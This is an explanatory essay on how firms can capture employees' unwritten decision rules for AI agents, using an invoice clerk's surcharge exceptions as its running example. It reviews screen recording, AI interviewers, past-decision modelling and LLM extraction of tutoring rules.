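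When the researchers withheld the screenshots from the model that wrote the skills, GPT-5.5's average score fell by nearly 11 points, which erased the entire gain over having no skill. A firm that keeps only a log of clicks to protect its employees' privacy may lose much of what makes the recording useful.

In one example, the agent had to book a restaurant table for ten and deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming. The skill told it to recheck fields that might reset between pages and to confirm only at the end, and the agent met all eight requirements. With guidance that two other methods had extracted from the same demonstration, it made the main booking but left the rest incomplete. Recordings probably convey order and dependencies like these well because they are visible on a screen. However, the researchers discarded any demonstration that ended wrongly or left out a key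 step. A recording of an ordinary day at the clerk's desk may have either fault, and it doesn't state what the clerk was trying to do.

### Marble Cognition

Several companies sell this as a product. Marble Cognition, a start-up in Munich, launched on 2 November 2026 with $3.75 million of funding. *Marble Cognition raises $3.75M for its AI agent workers* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the company's desktop application, which records screenshots, clicks and keystrokes while people work and turns them into a process map that AI agents can follow. The company then supplies the agents, called Coworkers, to take over the most repetitive work, while people stay involved in important decisions.

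Marble says it anonymises the data, lets customers review the data before it reaches any AI model, and can run all the processing on the customer's own systems. It also says the software learns to recognise private use, such as Facebook at lunchtime, and leaves it out. Given the results of GUIGuard-Bench, a customer should test the anonymisation on its own screens before relying on it.

Felix Rösner, one of the founders, says of the agents, "They do it the same way your best people do." That requires someone to know whose way is best. In a WONDERBREAD test, models ranked several people's written procedures for the same task by quality, and their rankings agreed with a human's rankings only slightly better than chance. Those were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. But no model can settle whether the clerk is right to pay the haulier at 6% over by watching the clerk do it.

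Demand for such products is high. Skan AI, which also records on-screen work and builds agents from it, raised $63 million in August 2026 and has seven of the ten biggest US banks as customers (Dina, 2026, *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them*).

### What a recording cannot show

Suppose the clerk has an invoice for 500 parts open beside the order and the goods receipt, and all three match. Nothing on the screen moves for four minutes. Then the clerk closes the invoice without approving it and opens the next one.

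During those four minutes the clerk was on a desk phone to the warehouse, was told that it "should all be there", and did not believe it. The recording shows none of this. A microphone might have picked up the clerk's half of the call, but not the warehouse's half, which was the part that mattered.

The clerk's decision was also a decision not to act. Task mining software would have logged a click on "Hold", but leaving an invoice for later looks the same in the log as taking a coffee break.

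A recording also does not show what the clerk noticed and ignored. For example, an out-of-sequence invoice number can be a sign of fraud, but the clerk may know that this supplier's numbers are always out of sequence. The screenshot shows the number, but not that the clerk read it and dismissed it. An agent that has not learned to ignore this supplier's irregular numbering may send all of its invoices for review.

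Companies differ on how much of this their tools can recover. Distyl says its product, which learns from videos of experts at work, captures edge cases and "the why in addition to the how". OpenAI tells users to add "hidden preferences" and decision points to the skill after recording. Anthropic recommends talking while recording to give Claude context it can't get from the screen alone, such as why the user skips a step. These positions may be compatible, since Distyl's product also takes in transcripts, and the reasons it captures could come from what the experts say.

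Narration does seem to help. Verses Over Variables reports that the strongest parts of the resulting document, including a checklist used before publication, came entirely from the voice track. *Video-as-Experience* (2026) goes further by having a model learn directly from tutorial videos with sound, without first reducing them to a list of actions. But narrating is thinking aloud under another name. It works for the invoices that the clerk is narrating, and nobody will keep it up for the weeks of background recording that rare cases require. (Some newer tools ask the employee questions while they watch.)

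### How long it takes to record a rare exception

Suppose that on one invoice in 200 the clerk phones the warehouse, doubts the answer and leaves the invoice unpaid. The chance that any one invoice is not a case like this is 1 − 0.005, or 0.995. If the cases come at random, the chance that a run of *n* invoices contains none of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of recording at least one is therefore:

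1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

A firm that records 200 invoices has about a 63% chance of catching a one-in-200 event at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 invoices, or two months of recording if the clerk handles 300 a month. The last column below gives the chance of recording at least three cases, which is closer to what someone would need to compare them.

| Invoices recorded | At least one case | At least three cases |
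|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 63% | 8% |
| 600 | 95% | 58% |
| 1,260 | 99.8% | 95% |

The first row represents a demonstration of roughly ten minutes, at two minutes per invoice. The clerk could choose to demonstrate a difficult invoice, but only if they already think of it as an exception.

Real exceptions are often harder to catch than this because they do not occur at random. The haulier adds its fuel surcharge only in winter, so 600 invoices recorded between May and August would contain no example of it. There may also be many kinds of exception. If there were ten, each affecting one invoice in 200, the chance that 600 invoices included all ten would be only about 60%. Since nobody knows how many kinds there are, it is impossible to tell from the recordings alone when it is safe to stop.

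System logs are much better in this respect. Five years of invoices at 300 a month is 18,000, which would include about 90 of the clerk's doubtful ones. But the log would show them only as late payments, mixed in with those the firm made late for ordinary reasons.

### Why seeing it once is not enough

If the recorder does catch one of these cases, the recording shows a four-minute pause followed by an unpaid invoice. From this, a model could write a rule to hold invoices from this supplier, orders of 500 parts, or anything that arrives on a Friday. It might also treat the pause as a break and write no rule. Verses Over Variables advises users to "treat every specific value as a suspect" when they edit a recorded skill, and to test it on a case they did not record.

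More examples would rule out some of these explanations. For example, a second case with 80 parts on a Tuesday would eliminate two of them. But the clerk was going by how the person on the phone sounded, which more screen recordings would not capture.

The recording provides a supplier, a date and an invoice number, which is enough to start a critical decision interview. The interviewer can show the clerk that screen in the same week and ask what happened during those four minutes.

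## AI interviewers and avatars that watch and ask

A critical decision interview works best soon after the event, but few firms could send someone to the clerk's desk whenever something unusual happens. An AI interviewer is a language model that questions employees by voice or text and chooses its own follow-up questions, and it can be available all day. A screen-watching avatar is an AI interviewer, with or without a face, that also sees the employee's screen and asks about what it sees.

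### How an AI interviewer works

Someone first gives the model a goal, such as finding out when the clerk approves invoices above the 2% limit. The model keeps a record of the answers and uses it to choose the next question. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system that transcribes each spoken answer and sends it to GPT-5.1 along with the interview guide and the conversation so far. The model then asks a follow-up or moves on to the next topic.

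In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) split an AI interviewer's work among three agents. One checks whether an earlier answer has already covered a planned question, another rewords questions to fit what the person has said, and a third writes the follow-ups. The researchers wrote all the main questions, whereas some other systems have the model write questions under broad headings. Prepared questions make the interview easier to control. But a firm can't prepare a question about an exception it has never heard of, so it would probably do better to prepare a few broad questions about difficult cases and give the AI plenty of freedom to follow up.

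Models also need to avoid asking the same thing twice. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) describes an interviewer that adapts its questions to how much the employee knows. Its instructions for advanced respondents call for open questions from a new angle, and tell the model to discard any question that repeats an earlier one or invites a yes or no. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) includes a similar check for repeats. Such checks are worth having. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' study, their AI interviewer repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages that had nothing to do with the topic. They threw out that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. (Their model was very small by current standards, so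 a newer one should be less prone to this.)

The model should also look for gaps and contradictions. If the clerk says everything more than 2% over goes on hold, and later mentions paying the haulier at 5% over, the model can ask the clerk how the two statements fit together. It is much less likely to catch an account that is consistent but wrong.

Finally, the model drafts the rule and the clerk corrects it. Suppose the draft rule allows the fuel surcharge from December to February. The clerk may never have put dates on the haulier's winter, but can see that the draft is wrong because the first surcharge usually arrives in November.

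### How AI interviewers compare with human ones

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text chat, either by the AI or by one of two people with some training, about asking for help with their studies. Deng and colleagues asked homeowners about buying windows and doors. Their AI interviewed 139 homeowners aloud, professional interviewers spoke to 24, and another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-ups.

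| Study | Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guven and colleagues | Questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| | Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| | Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| | How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| | People who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |
| Deng and colleagues | Words per interview | 952 | 1,404 |
| | Customer needs found in 24 interviews | about 112 | 109 |
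| | Cost per interview | $33 | $163 |

The students' AI interviewer asked more questions largely because it produced each one in about 3 seconds, while the human interviewers, who had to read and type, took 39. Humans would be much faster in a spoken interview. Seven of the 20 AI interviews also reached the researchers' limit on questions, so the AI's average number of questions partly reflects that limit. The difference in how specific the answers were may be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of about 0.7 points for the human interviewers.

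Homeowners said more to the professionals, but the AI covered more of the planned themes in three of the four parts of the interview. On how people had chosen their windows, it covered an average of 7.3 of the nine themes, compared with 6.1 for the professionals. Depth was similar in two parts, while the AI went deeper in one and the professionals went deeper in the other. This is a good result for the AI, but Deng and colleagues separately recruited the homeowners whom the professionals interviewed, so the comparison was not randomised.

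On the same budget of about $5,000, the AI found 238 customer needs and the professionals found 109. The AI's advantage came from interviewing nearly six times as many people, which doesn't help a firm that has only one clerk. That firm would pay less for each interview, but it should not expect the AI to get more information from the clerk than a professional would.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether fuller interviews help an AI predict what someone will do, which is closer to what automation needs. They gave a model each person's interview and some questionnaire answers, then asked it to predict that person's ratings of several advertisements. Predictions based on the AI interviews were no more accurate than those based on answers to fixed questions (both scored 74% on a measure of closeness to the real ratings). People's reactions to advertisements are probably less consistent than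 a clerk's treatment of invoices, so follow-up questions may be more useful in an accounts office. Still, a richer transcript does not by itself show that the resulting workflow will make the right decisions.

Neither study tried to elicit expert know-how, and Guven and colleagues still recommend expert human interviewers wherever a project can afford them. The other comparisons that Deng and colleagues review mostly favour AI. In a large field experiment on job interviews, for example, voice agents achieved better hiring outcomes than professional recruiters. But in a study of only 11 interviews, people found the conversation with the AI less interesting and less satisfying, although their answers were of similar quality.

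### Are people more candid with an AI?

The clerk breaks a written rule every winter, so the firm needs an interviewer the clerk will admit this to. An AI might help. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites long-standing research suggesting that people give less biased answers to sensitive questions when there is no human interviewer. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a questionnaire that asked people, after an AI interview, how confident they felt about sharing opinions with the interviewer. The study had no human interviews for comparison. Cawley (2026), in *An exit interview is an expensive time to discover a management problem*, covers a report claiming that departing workers would be more honest with an AI than with a human.

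What people disclose is stronger evidence than how they feel or what they expect to do. People may also find it easier to refuse an AI. In Guven and colleagues' study, all 22 skipped questions were in AI interviews. The researchers suggest that people may feel less social pressure to answer a machine, or that the later follow-ups felt repetitive. The clerk still has to consider which managers will read the answer, whether a person or an AI asks the question.

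### Asking at the moment of the decision

Suppose a screen-watching avatar is running when the clerk opens an invoice from the haulier for €3,150 against an order of €3,000. The clerk scrolls down to the fuel charge and clicks "Approve". The avatar has the written procedure, under which this invoice should have gone on hold, so it asks, "This is 5% over the order. What did you look at before you approved it?" The clerk says it was the fuel charge, which this haulier adds every winter. The avatar asks whether the same charge would be all right from another haulier. The clerk says no, only from this one, and not above 6%.

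This takes less than a minute, and the clerk doesn't have to remember anything because the invoice is still open. The avatar's question is open-ended, so the clerk can't just agree with it.

Few tests of systems that watch and ask have been published, and there seem to be none on office work like the clerk's. The closest is *ClearFairy* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant for web page designers. The designers talk as they work, and a model groups their words, actions and screenshots into separate decisions. It then rates the explanation for each decision as strong, weak or empty. A strong explanation might cite something specific in the situation, draw on earlier experience or give reasons for rejecting an alternative. If the explanation is weak or empty, the system places a written question beside the relevant part of the design, and the designer can finish what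 they are doing before answering.

Twelve professional designers worked for 30 minutes with this system and for 30 minutes just thinking aloud. They gave strong explanations for 83% of their decisions with the system's questions, compared with 14% without them. They said the questions led them to explain choices that felt too natural to mention.

However, the model that decided when to ask also graded the explanations, and in an earlier check it agreed with human raters on only about 80% of decisions. A strong explanation may also be false, because people who invent reasons for their choices can invent detailed ones, particularly if an assistant keeps asking until they do.

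A firm should also be cautious about ClearFairy's guesses. Once it has some answers, it starts to guess the designer's reasons, and the designer can click "Correct" or give a different explanation. The designers accepted 85% of these guesses, some after changes. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that the guesses matched the designers' reasoning, but clicking a button is also easier than explaining yourself. If an avatar suggested that the clerk had approved the invoice because the haulier was reliable, a busy clerk might well click "Correct" even if that was not the reason. It would be safer to let the clerk answer first and show the guess afterwards.

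Son and colleagues had a model predict the designers' next actions with and without the captured decisions. In two-thirds of cases, the designers preferred the predictions that used them.

### When nothing on the screen prompts a question

ClearFairy finds weak explanations by listening to people who are already talking about their work. A clerk mostly works in silence, so an avatar needs another way to decide when to ask. If it asked about every invoice, at 300 a month, the clerk would soon stop giving useful answers. If it asked only when the clerk departed from the written procedure, it would interrupt far less and would catch the surcharge, but it would miss decisions that look normal.

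For example, the clerk rings the warehouse about a delivery from the supplier that often sends too few parts. The person who answers says, "Two hundred and forty. I've just been through the boxes." The clerk then opens the invoice for 240 parts, which matches the order and the goods receipt, and approves it. The avatar asks nothing because the clerk has done what the procedure requires. It records that the invoice matched and the clerk paid it. But if the answer on the phone had been vaguer, the clerk would have left the same invoice unpaid.

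*ALLOY* (2025), which describes a system that builds agent workflows from demonstrations, acknowledges a similar limitation.

One remedy is to ask some questions regardless of what is on the screen. At the end of the day, the avatar could ask, "Did anything that wasn't on your screen affect what you paid today?" If the clerk mentions the call to the warehouse, the avatar could ask what the warehouse might have said that would have stopped the payment. The clerk might answer, "If they'd said it should all be there, I'd have waited."

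The firm now knows about the phone calls and has an example of an answer the clerk doesn't trust. It learned this only because someone thought to include the first question, and it still doesn't know how the clerk tells a real count from a guess.

### What a voice or a face adds

Talking is quicker than typing for most people, and the clerk can talk without leaving the invoice. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents liked both text and voice interviews but answered them in different styles. A firm that compares interviews from several employees should therefore use the same mode for all of them.

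A synthetic voice doesn't seem to make an interview feel like a conversation with a person. In Deng and colleagues' recordings, people who spoke to the AI sounded no more positive or energetic than those who answered fixed questions, and less so than those interviewed by a professional. The AI also worked only from transcripts, so it could not respond to hesitation or a doubtful tone. It would miss the clerk's pause before "it's usually fine", which may be the best clue that there is more to ask about.

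The evidence that a face helps is even weaker. ClearFairy has no face or voice, and its questions worked well, so a firm should probably care more about what an avatar can see and when it asks questions than about how it looks.

### Sona8 and other products

Sona8, a San Francisco start-up, sells AI voice agents that interview employees by phone or in a web browser. The company says it has conducted more than 10,000 interviews for over 20 organisations, according to *Sona8 launches AI voice agents for staff interviews* (Mitchell, 2026). Each interview lasts 10 to 20 minutes and is in the worker's own language. People without a desk or company laptop can take part by phone. Managers receive a list of themes, with the number of people who raised each one and the exact sentences in which they raised it.

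Sona8 says that 87.5% of the people invited to one project took part, and that 400 interviews there identified 35 uses for AI and 13 barriers. This is a sensible way to find out which jobs are worth automating, but whether it would yield the rules for doing one of them is less clear. The clerk's surcharge might come up in 20 minutes, but only one person in the firm would mention it, so a manager who reads the most common themes first may never reach it. With the exact sentences, someone can check whether a summary has dropped the conditions on a rule.

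Independent evidence on the product is lacking. Sona8 is testing its method with researchers at the Technical University of Munich and MIT, but one of its founders, Thilo Tamme, is an author of some of the research. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes a randomised trial among about 2,000 consultants at a strategy firm, comparing a weekly conversation with an AI agent, human-led listening based on surveys, and no structured listening. The trial would measure suggestions, well-being and job performance, so even good results would not show whether the AI had captured the consultants' know-how correctly.

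Other companies are closer to workflow automation. Ontora, which is listed by Sona8's start-up programme, Y Combinator, uses agents to interview every employee repeatedly and turns the answers into maps of processes, decision rules and handoffs for other AI agents to use. It says this takes days, compared with four months and 50 to 100 interviews for a consulting firm. Outset combines audio, video and screen sharing in its interviews, according to *Emerging Builders Spotlight*, a page from the venture capital firm 8VC. In 8VC's *Worktrace*, a company that already analyses screens says it also wants people to narrate their work, so that it can capture thinking they never write down. All these descriptions come from the companies or their backers, not from tests.

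### Finding knowledge scattered among employees

When no single person has all the relevant knowledge, an organization can interview everyone or let the AI work out whom to ask. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach in simulated companies. Its agent had to describe a database table, including what each column meant, what type of data it held and how the columns might relate to each other.

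The companies had 20, 75 or 200 employees, all played by a language model. They had from two to 20 levels of management, and the number of informal connections between colleagues also varied. Three runs of each combination of settings made 864 simulations in total.

At the start of each one, a single employee knew everything about the table. The researchers then let facts about its columns spread through the company as a disease would, with each employee becoming less likely to pass a fact on as time went by. They modelled the rate of transmission as

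β(*t*) = β₀*e*^(−γ*t*)

where β₀ is the initial rate and γ determines how quickly it falls. By the end, some employees knew several columns, some knew one and many knew none.

The agent had the table's name, column names and the official hierarchy, but not the informal connections. It started with a random employee at the lowest level, to avoid bothering managers. After each answer, it rewrote its description, scored it from 0 to 10, listed what was missing and decided whether to continue or try someone else. If an employee named a colleague who might know more, the agent moved that colleague to the top of its list of people to ask.

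This worked well as a search method. In companies of 200, the agent contacted employees about 36 times on average (counting repeat visits) and reached the one who knew everything in only 14% of runs, yet its descriptions were nearly as good, by its own scoring, as those from companies of 20. Across all the simulations, reaching that employee had almost no correlation with how faithful the description was to the original. Without informal connections, the agent needed about 36 contacts, compared with 15 in the best-connected companies, where its descriptions also scored higher.

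The agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of simulations, meaning that its final description mentioned every column. This measure is less informative than the others because the agent had the column names from the start. A language model that compared the descriptions with the originals rated them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent also rated its own work somewhat too highly. Its average score fell from 7.43 to 6.75 once it could see the original, which is a good reason to have employees correct the draft instead of relying on the AI's own check.

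The agent recovered dispersed knowledge, although Zuin and colleagues call it tacit. Each simulated employee had a written summary of what they knew, so the agent never met anyone who knew something but could not put it into words. For the clerk's firm, the test is most relevant to the 6% ceiling. An agent like this could learn from the clerk that a buyer agreed the surcharge, then ask the buyer why the limit is 6%. It would help less with the clerk's judgement of what the warehouse says, which neither the clerk nor anyone else in the firm could explain.

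Simulated employees may also be easier to interview than real ones. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests this by running the same five AI interviewers on simulated participants and on 450 real people. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying their agent on real employees at Kunumi, a Brazilian AI company where several of the researchers work. They report better documentation so far, but give no figures.

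## Working out unstated rules from past decisions

Nobody in the clerk's firm can explain how the clerk tells a real count from a guess, but the accounts system has kept every decision the clerk has made, along with the details of each invoice. An analyst can try to work out the clerk's rules from those records. Where the records lack enough detail, screen recordings can supply more.

More than 60 years ago, psychologists started using simple formulas to work out the unstated rules behind people's past decisions. Language models can now do this from conversations and documents, and they give the rules in words.

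### Fitting a formula to someone's judgement

Much of this research uses the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Suppose a doctor has to judge how ill a patient is. The doctor can't see the illness itself, only cues such as temperature and test results. The lens model treats the doctor's judgement as one function of those cues and the patient's true condition as another. The more closely the two functions match, the more accurate the doctor is.

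Paul Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out how to write the judge's side as a weighted sum (he is not the Hoffman who wrote the manual for interviewers):

*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Here *J* is the judgement, each *x* is a cue expressed as a number, and each *w* is the weight of that cue. The analyst collects many of the judge's decisions and uses regression to find the weights that bring the sum closest to those decisions. For the clerk, *J* might be how willing the clerk is to pay, and the cues might include the percentage over the order, the supplier and the month. The formula relates the cues to the decisions but doesn't describe how the clerk reaches them, so even if it predicts well, the clerk may not be adding anything up.

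Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a formula could be more accurate than the person it copied. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients was, using only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula with 11 cues to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the psychologists and the formulas with those diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on.

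The formulas were only slightly more accurate than the psychologists. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings (1 would be perfect). But the advantage usually held for new patients. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas still beat the psychologists they modeled.

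### Why the copy can beat the original

Goldberg points out that a clinician gets bored, tired, ill or distracted, so may rate the same patient differently on different days. These random errors can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula keeps the clinician's usual weighting of the cues and applies it the same way every time.

It also loses something, because the psychologist may notice meaningful patterns that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg's equation for the formula's advantage subtracts this loss from the benefit of consistency:

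advantage = *G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₛ measures how well the formula reproduces the judge's own ratings, and *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the same cues predicts the truth. *G* is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. *C* measures how far the judge was right to depart from the formula. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The formula's consistency therefore raised accuracy by about 0.07, and losing the patterns it missed lowered accuracy by about 0.05, which leaves roughly the 0.03 gain that he observed.

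Later reviews found the same advantage, but suggest that it is smaller for experienced people. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings. Judges' answers had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, while formulas copied from the judges averaged 0.64. The formulas' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise and when they had to find the cues themselves. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks, including decisions by bank loan officers, and excluded studies that gave judges feedback. The formula did better in 42 of the tasks, but its average advantage was 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to rule out chance.

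An experienced clerk is in the less favourable group on both counts, because they phone the warehouse to find cues that aren't on the invoice.

A weighted sum can miss a rule like the fuel surcharge. Suppose the formula starts from the 2% limit and adds one allowance for the haulier and another for winter. The clerk gives the haulier nothing extra in July, so the first allowance must be zero. The clerk gives other suppliers nothing extra in winter, so the second must be zero too. But the clerk gives the haulier four extra percentage points in winter, and the formula would add none. Paul Hoffman also describes formulas that multiply cues together, so that one counts only when another is present. Such a formula would capture the surcharge if the analyst thought to combine the haulier with the season.

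A formula copied from a judge's decisions also repeats the judge's habitual mistakes. If the clerk never checks for duplicate invoices, the formula won't either. Formulas fitted to real outcomes avoid this, and they have a longer record of success. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a 1954 book by Paul Meehl that reviewed studies in which such formulas predicted better than trained professionals. A firm that knows which of its past payments were right should fit its formula to that record. Goldberg proposed copying the judge for cases where nobody has a reliable record of the right answers, and most accounts departments probably don't have one.

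### Inferring teachers' rules with a language model

The formulas need cues that somebody has already turned into numbers. Cho and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested whether a language model could infer experts' rules directly from conversations.

They used maths tutoring data from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, for which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had collected 700 excerpts from text-chat sessions with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and an experienced teacher then wrote an alternative reply. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that he has ten left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point. The teacher suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

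The same researchers had also produced a framework from interviews and observation, a form of cognitive task analysis. Two teachers rewrote tutors' replies to make them more useful and caring, then met a researcher each week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Two more teachers checked the result, which has three steps:

1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip.
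2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as motivating the student or diagnosing the mistake.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, which was as many as it could take in at once. Each included both the novice's reply and the teacher's. They asked the model to compare the replies and extract the decisions that expert teachers make before responding. (GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before the interview framework came out, so it could not simply have remembered it.)

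The model produced eight steps for the tutor: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and finish with encouragement.

The researchers compared this guidance with no guidance and with three other kinds. GPT-4o wrote the first from its general knowledge, without seeing any conversations. It wrote the second after seeing the conversations, but had to use three steps, like the interview framework. The third was the interview framework itself.

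In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations it had not seen. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second study, 456 people who had never tutored maths each read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers calculated how far the novices' scores fell short of the expert teachers' scores.

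| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's general knowledge | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 320 conversations, free format | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 320 conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Interview framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The free-format guidance from conversations did best in both studies. It beat the interview framework by 0.246 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies. When novices wrote them, it narrowed the gap with the experts by 0.517 points more than the framework did, and novices using it scored about as well as the experts.

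Requiring three steps lowered the score by only 0.093 points in the first study, but in the second it removed nearly all the benefit of the conversations. The three-step version may have lost details that a beginner needs. A firm that wants the clerk's rules in its standard template should let the model write them freely first, then fit them to the template.

### What the replies gained

Most of the improvement over the interview framework was in how caring the replies were. GPT-4o's replies gained 0.45 points for caring, 0.17 for usefulness and 0.12 for sounding human, though the gain in usefulness could be due to chance. The novices' replies gained 0.82 points for caring, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant.

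The likely reason is that two of the eight steps are instructions to encourage the student, one of them near the start. In the interview framework, encouraging the student is one of ten strategies, and motivating them is one of ten intentions. A novice can easily follow the instruction to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of replies from novices given the eight steps opened with something like "Great job", compared with about 40% from novices whose guidance came from GPT-4o's general knowledge.

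Cho and colleagues see their results as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. But the four teachers could surely have said that a tutor should start with some encouragement. It seems more likely that this advice was hard to see in the list of options the interviews produced. In Collins's terms, the missing knowledge was relational, and a better question might have brought it out.

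To show that the model had learned something about teaching maths, the researchers replaced its guidance with general teaching tips from two university websites. Overall scores did not differ significantly, which is a poor result for an elaborate method, but the model's guidance from conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness. Tips on teaching writing did worse overall, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms. So the model seems to have extracted some knowledge specific to maths. But since its guidance was not clearly more useful than the interview framework, the teachers may have conveyed much of that knowledge themselves.

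The researchers also varied the number of conversations. With one to three, the replies were better than the original novices' but varied a lot and scored around or below the experts'. With enough conversations, they scored consistently above the experts', and adding more made little difference. Cho and colleagues argue that this learning curve shows the model was extracting decision patterns and not just copying a style. The evidence for that is weak, because a style also takes several examples to learn. A level curve also wouldn't show that the model had found every exception at the clerk's firm, because missing a rule that applies to one invoice in 200 would hardly change the average score.

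### Whether the scores can be trusted

GPT-4o extracted the guidance, wrote the replies in the first study and did the scoring in both, so its scores may have favoured its own kind of writing. The researchers had a different model, Grok 4 Fast, score the replies again, and the main results held. They also asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 replies. The tutors' rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) and particularly well on caring (0.79). They agreed less on usefulness (0.54), so the scoring was less reliable there, and usefulness matters more for teaching.

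The scores for the expert teachers are also odd. GPT-4o rated the replies it wrote with the free-format guidance 0.68 points above the teachers' replies, and those it wrote without guidance almost level with them. But when Wang and colleagues asked human teachers to rate replies, the experts' replies scored higher than every model's. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the earlier one used GPT-4 and Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to penalise giving away the answer. Still, it would be premature to conclude that the guided model teaches better than the teachers, particularly as nobody measured whether any child learned more.

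Cho and colleagues repeated the first study in full with newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guidance from conversations again beat the interview framework, but it was not significantly better than guidance the same models wrote without seeing any conversations. This suggests that the models could already produce most of the useful guidance in the conversations on their own. A firm has more to gain from showing a model its past decisions, because the model won't already have details such as which haulier may add a surcharge. But the model must be capable enough. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the extracted guidance did no better than no guidance.

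### One framework from one set of interviews

These checks varied the model, the scorer and how the model accessed the conversations, but they all used the same interview framework as the comparison. That framework came from only four teachers, and it lists possible errors, strategies and intentions without matching strategies to errors. In the original study, teachers chose the error, strategy and intention for each conversation. Human raters' preference scores for GPT-4's replies were 76% higher when it had those choices than when it didn't. Cho and colleagues supplied the framework blank, so the model or the novice had to make the choices.

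A fairer comparison would be with a guide that experienced teachers had written for beginners, with examples. The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single field in which experts' behaviour is fairly easy to observe, and suggest trying the method in others, such as sales and negotiation. Their results are a good reason to study decisions as well as interviewing people, but they don't show that a model's account would be better than the answers from a thorough critical decision interview.

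### Two rules that fit the same decisions

Even a perfect record of someone's decisions may fit more than one rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose the clerk's log contains these invoices:

| Supplier | Month | Order | Invoice | Over by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haulier | November | €1,500 | €1,575 | 5% | Paid |
| Haulier | December | €2,400 | €2,496 | 4% | Paid |
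| Haulier | January | €2,500 | €2,700 | 8% | Held |
| Haulier | February | €3,600 | €3,708 | 3% | Paid |
| Packaging supplier | January | €1,000 | €1,010 | 1% | Paid |
| Steel supplier | February | €5,000 | €5,450 | 9% | Held |

One rule that fits is "this haulier may add a surcharge", with a ceiling of 6% for the haulier and 2% for everyone else. Another is "small differences may pass", with a ceiling of 6% for every supplier. Both give the right decision on all six invoices, because only the haulier has ever overbilled by 2% to 6%. Another hundred of its winter invoices would also fit both rules. A workflow could therefore reproduce every past decision and still follow the wrong rule.

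An invoice from the packaging supplier for €1,040 against a €1,000 order would distinguish the two rules, because the firm would hold it under the first and pay it under the second. If the firm has adopted the second rule, it will pay small overcharges from any supplier. The written 2% limit is some reason to prefer the first rule, but not a conclusive one, since experienced employees sometimes ignore a written limit altogether.

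Even the first rule is too broad, because these six invoices don't show that the surcharge is limited to winter. Only a summer invoice from the haulier could show that.

The psychologists' ratings that Goldberg used are a real example of the same problem. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed them with formulas that account for how widely a patient's scores are spread, and these formulas fitted the ratings better than the weighted sum did. So a formula can predict a judge's decisions fairly well, and even be more accurate than the judge, without being the best description of how the judge decides.

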